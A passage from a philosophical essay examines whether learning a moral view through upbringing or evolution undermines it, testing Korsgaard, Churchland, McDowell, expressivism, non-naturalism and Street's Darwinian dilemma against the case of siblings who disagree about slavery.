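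Part of the answer needs no moral standard. Her parents had told her that enslaved mothers soon forget their children, and at the auction she saw that this was false. But her brother may know that the mother grieves and think it doesn't matter. Then they disagree only about whether the mother's grief matters.

### What a causal story can show

Christine Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, separates explaining a moral practice from justifying its claims on us. Her example is Bernard Mandeville's ironic suggestion that politicians invented virtue to keep people in line. She grants that this could be a reasonable explanation of how moral practices arose, and that an invention can be real. But she argues that people who believed it would no longer see why they should give up anything important for morality.

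Suppose the woman similarly learns that her grandfather began to preach that God had ordained slavery only after he had bought his first slaves. This shows that he would probably have preached the same thing whether or not it was true. His preaching therefore gives her no reason to believe that God ordained slavery, although the discovery doesn't prove that slavery is wrong.

Her belief that separating mothers and children is cruel has causes too. Perhaps her parents taught it to her because their own parents had taught it to them, and would have done so whether or not it was true. Whether that should worry her depends on what could make such a belief true or false, and the main theories of morality disagree about that.

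### Moral learning as a skill

Churchland, who thinks people learn moral prototypes from examples, would say that the woman has become better at understanding her social world. He sees no significant difference between how brains learn science and how they learn morality. Courts and legislatures collect experience over centuries and revise the rules, much as scientific institutions revise theories. Cultures have disagreed about nature as well as morality, but few people conclude from this that scientific knowledge is impossible.

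This view explains how people can use their training to criticise what it taught them. Physicists trained in Newton's mechanics, for example, used that training to discover where the theory fails. Churchland doesn't claim to deduce moral conclusions from facts about the brain. He says a theory of the brain would be no more a theory of justice than a theory of the stars.

The comparison with science is weakest on what counts as failure. Physicists who prefer different theories still agree that a wrong prediction is a failure, but a plantation can make its owner rich while ruining the lives of the people who work on it. Churchland says that children from bad surroundings may acquire prototypes that work there but fail in the wider society. In a slave society, though, the woman's new outlook fails in this sense, since she may lose her friends and her inheritance because of it. The philosopher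 Owen Flanagan doubts that moral outlooks make much real progress and suggests that they shift in no particular direction as circumstances change.

Churchland could reply that a society that ignores what enslaved people experience is like a science that throws away much of its data. This is a good reply if everyone's suffering counts as data. The brother denies that it does, and skill in managing social life won't show that he is wrong.

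### Reflective endorsement

Korsgaard looks for the standard in reflection. People can step back from an impulse and ask whether it is a reason to act. In her view, "reason" refers to "a kind of reflective success", so a desire gives people a reason if they endorse it on reflection. A norm that came from training can therefore have full authority if it survives this test.

One of Korsgaard's examples shows how learning the cause of a feeling can change its authority. A lawyer's client has died, leaving his money to medical research, and the lawyer finds a later, valid will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew. She would hate herself for suppressing it, but she has read David Hume and believes she disapproves of injustice only because unjust acts generally damage the system of justice. Suppressing this will would remain secret and do no damage. She may still feel the disapproval as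 strongly as ever, but she no longer regards it as a good reason to reveal the will. The woman in the slavery case might likewise feel uneasy eating with black neighbours for years after she has stopped taking the feeling as evidence of anything.

Hume thought that the moral sense passes a test of this kind because it approves of its own origins in sympathy. The rationalist critic whom Francis Hutcheson imagined would object that such approval is trivial. The brother's case supports the critic, since a moral sense trained to admire mastery may also approve of its own origins. Hutcheson answered that we can judge our moral sense from its own point of view, or from that of benevolence or self-interest, but never from outside all three. If he is right, we can ask the brother to consider benevolence, but nothing outside his outlook makes him give it any weight.

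Korsgaard admits that reflection alone leaves "an element of relativism". What a person can endorse depends on her practical identity, the description under which she values herself. The brother values himself as the master of an estate. Korsgaard answers that he has a more basic identity. He needs some conception of himself to have any reasons, and he needs it because he is human, not because he is a master. If he treats his reasons as real, he must therefore value his own humanity. She extends this to the humanity of others by arguing that reasons are public, drawing on Wittgenstein's argument against a private language.

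The brother will resist extending the argument to others. He can agree that his humanity matters to him and ask why anyone else's should. Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, asks how the reflective self determines what its reasons are, and the slavery case shows why this is hard to answer. If endorsement creates reasons, the brother's endorsement seems as good as his sister's. But if he has a reason to free the people he owns whatever he endorses, reflection can at best discover that reason. Korsgaard's argument about humanity is meant to avoid this choice by showing that he is already committed to more than he admits, but it succeeds only if valuing himself commits him to valuing the people he owns.

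### Second nature

John McDowell thinks that a good upbringing enables a person to recognize reasons that are really there. In *Mind and World* (1994), he calls the habits of thought and action that people acquire this way their second nature. He denies that natural science could describe these reasons in its own terms. In a line that Papineau and Tanney quote, he says the structure of reasons "stubbornly resists being appropriated" by a naturalism that treats nature as the realm of law. On his view, a complete record of the woman's brain would leave out the reasons she learned to recognize.

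The best argument for this view is that training is often necessary for seeing something real. A radiologist can see a tumour in an image where an untrained person sees only grey. Her training explains why she sees it, but that is no reason to doubt her. McDowell's view also naturally explains how the woman could criticise what she had been taught. He compares moral reflection to repairing a ship at sea, where the sailors can replace any plank but must stand on the others as they work. She relied on the lesson about mothers and children while she replaced the lesson about slavery.

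But her brother also repaired his outlook, by keeping the lesson about slavery and dropping his early sympathy. He can say that experience opened his eyes. A surgeon can check the radiologist's verdict by removing some tissue, but there is no similar check on the siblings' views. McDowell can say that the brother's upbringing wasn't decent, which seems right, though "decent" is already a moral word. This isn't a problem for McDowell, because he thinks it is a mistake to demand a justification from outside moral thinking. But the siblings can't use his account of second nature alone to determine which of them sees correctly.

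### Moral claims as expressions of attitudes

Expressivists such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard hold that someone who calls slavery wrong is primarily expressing an attitude, not describing a special kind of fact. Gibbard first described this state of mind as accepting norms, and later as something like having a plan. Both philosophers are comfortable with the idea that such states come from evolution and upbringing.

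On this view, the woman's training explains her disapproval, but when she says that slavery is wrong, she is talking about slavery, not about her training. If someone asks her whether slavery would be right if everybody had been raised to approve of it, she can say no, because she disapproves of one person owning another, whatever people think of it. Expressivism lets her say that slavery was wrong even when she approved of it, without adding moral facts to the causes of her belief.

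Calling her change an improvement is then another moral judgement, for instance that it is better to notice suffering than to ignore it. Her brother can use the same words to praise his own change. An expressivist will sincerely say that he is mistaken, but this too expresses the expressivist's attitude. Blackburn adds that a person can doubt her own views because she can imagine improvements that would lead her to give them up. Andy Egan objected in 2007 that this doesn't go far enough. If the brother's outlook would survive every change that he regards as an improvement, he seems entitled to conclude that he can't be wrong, though everyone else can.

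### Truths independent of any history

Non-naturalists such as Derek Parfit and David Enoch think that moral truths are not facts about attitudes, training or anything else that natural science studies. On this view, the woman's change is an improvement because she went from a false belief to a true one. The best argument for the view is that it fits what she thinks she discovered, which is that slavery was already wrong before anyone objected to it and that no amount of training could have made it right. The main difficulty is explaining how training could have led anyone to such truths, since on most versions of the view they cause nothing.

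Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, turned this difficulty into the best-known debunking argument, an argument that uses the causes of a belief to undermine it. Her target is realism about value, the claim that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. The argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
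2. Either this influence is related to the independent truths about value or it is not.
3. If it is not, our values could match those truths only by an incredible coincidence, so most of our value judgements are probably false.
4. If it is related to them, this must be because ancestors who grasped those truths had more descendants.
5. Science offers a better explanation of our values, which does not mention any such truths.
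6. So a realist must accept either an implausible scepticism or a bad scientific explanation.

Street supports the first premise with judgements that are common across cultures, for example that people have special duties to their children and a reason to return help. Creatures that thought the opposite would have left fewer descendants. She also argues that if humans had evolved more like lions, whose males kill the offspring of other males, we would probably have different views about infanticide. She thinks selection influenced our judgements indirectly, by acting on simpler tendencies that we share with other animals.

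For the third premise, Street compares a realist with someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. The natural objection is that people can correct their course by reasoning. Street answers that we can test a value judgement only against other value judgements, as the woman did when she condemned slavery by appealing to her belief about cruelty. If selection distorted nearly all of our value judgements, we would be using distorted judgements to correct one another.

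The fifth premise rests on what Street calls the adaptive link account, on which the judgement that one should return a favour works somewhat like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. The judgement links a situation to a response that helped our ancestors to reproduce, and it would have helped them whether or not it was true. The account also explains the widespread tendency to judge that outsiders deserve worse treatment than members of one's own group. Most realists can't explain this tendency by saying that our ancestors perceived a truth, because they think the judgement is false.

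### How realists reply

Parfit suggested to Street that humans may have evolved to respond to reasons, just as giraffes evolved long necks. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) also defends the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts, and argues that the three main objections to it are flawed. The idea is easier to defend if moral facts have effects. Nicholas Sturgeon, who thinks moral facts are a kind of natural fact, discussed in 1985 why widespread opposition to slavery first arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France and North America. One explanation, which he called controversial, is that slavery in the British and French colonies and the United States was worse than earlier forms. If that is right, the badness of slavery helped cause people to condemn it.

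A critic will say that the suffering was the cause, and that calling it bad adds nothing to the explanation. Sturgeon could answer that its badness consists partly in the suffering. Street thinks this kind of answer only postpones the problem, because we would still have to decide which natural facts are the moral ones, using the values that selection gave us. The brother could accept every fact about the mother's suffering and still deny that any of it is bad in a way that concerns him.

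Enoch accepts that moral truths don't cause our moral beliefs, but offers another explanation of why the two often match. Suppose that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection pushed our ancestors towards beliefs that helped them survive, and therefore towards beliefs that are often true, even though moral truths had no effect on selection. This explanation assumes a value in order to defend our knowledge of values, but people also rely on their senses to explain why the senses are reliable, so the assumption isn't obviously illegitimate. The explanation is less helpful for slavery, because selection favoured concern for one's own group. To conclude that a stranger's survival is as good as a cousin's, we need another moral premise, the one the siblings dispute.

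### From evolution to upbringing

Street says that any causal influence on our values could raise a similar dilemma if it meets two conditions. It must be extensive enough to lead to scepticism if it distorted our values, and its effects must have a better explanation than that it tracked the truth.

A single lesson doesn't meet the first condition, because the woman can check what she learned about slavery against everything else she learned. Her upbringing as a whole, together with her inborn tendencies, probably does meet it. Her old verdict easily meets the second condition, since her family profited from slavery. But her new verdict seems to meet it too. Her sympathy, her parents' lesson about cruelty and the sight of the auction explain why she condemns slavery, and Turner would say that nothing normative is missing from this explanation.

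So if the argument works against realism, it works against both verdicts, and it gives her no reason to reject the one she learned as a child while keeping the one she reached as an adult. She may say that greed distorts moral judgement and sympathy doesn't. That is very plausible, but it is a moral view about which influences to trust, and her brother thinks sympathy distorts moral judgement.

Upbringing also differs from natural selection in a way that helps the realist, because teachers, unlike selection, can have good grounds for the beliefs they instil. If a pupil accepts Pythagoras's theorem because her teacher drilled it into her, her belief traces back to people who proved it. Training passes on whatever support the belief had earlier, so "you believe that only because your parents taught you" is a serious objection only if the parents, and those who taught them, had no good grounds.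 For moral beliefs, this leads back to the question of what counts as a good ground.

### Arithmetic and the auction

The woman's parents also taught her by drill that 2 and 2 make 4, and a complete record of those lessons would give her no reason to doubt it. A defender of moral knowledge can therefore reply that training can't be what undermines a belief, because it would then undermine arithmetic too. This reply defeats the simple argument that a moral belief has no authority because someone learned it.

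It doesn't defeat Street's argument, which concerns what best explains the learning. She exempts beliefs about fires and predators because the best explanation of why they were useful is that there really were fires and predators. Something similar seems true of sums. If a storekeeper puts two barrels of flour beside two others and records five, he will run short, and notice, even if he trusts his arithmetic completely. The family's belief in slavery faced no such test, because the cotton sold just as well whether or not slavery was wrong.

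Justin Clarke-Doane questioned this contrast in 2012, arguing that explanations of this kind need only facts about the things counted, such as that two barrels and two other barrels are four barrels, and not independent truths about numbers. If he is right, a realist about numbers faces much the same difficulty as a realist about morality, and nobody can dismiss moral truths on this ground while taking numbers for granted. Even so, the storekeeper's shortage gives him a reason to correct his sum whether or not he already accepts the right one, whereas the woman's distress at the auction corrected her only because she already took a mother's grief to matter.

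### Who needs a further standard

Churchland needs a further standard, because skill and experience lead to the woman's verdict only if the experience of enslaved people counts. Korsgaard needs one too, unless valuing one's own humanity requires valuing everyone else's. Her argument that it does is the most ambitious attempt to give the brother a reason he can't refuse, but he would reject its weakest step, the move from valuing his own humanity to valuing other people's. Parfit and Enoch already have a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's training, but they need a better account of how trained people could recognise it.

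McDowell and the expressivists deny that moral criticism needs a standard from outside moral thinking. Their position is stronger than it may seem, because we can't test all our factual beliefs from outside those beliefs either. They can say without hesitation that the brother is wrong and give moral reasons, though those reasons may all fail to persuade him.

Street also denies the need for a standard independent of our attitudes. In her view, truths about value depend on the attitudes people have, however they came to have them. On one version she describes, a judgement about a person's reasons is mistaken if it would not survive scrutiny in light of that person's other values. This explains the woman's change well, because her approval of slavery conflicted with her belief about cruelty. Her brother may be mistaken too, if he still loves his own children and can find no relevant difference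 between them and the boy at the auction. But if his values were completely consistent, this version would imply that he had made no mistake about his reasons. That is a serious drawback, even though the view avoids the problem of how we could know moral truths.
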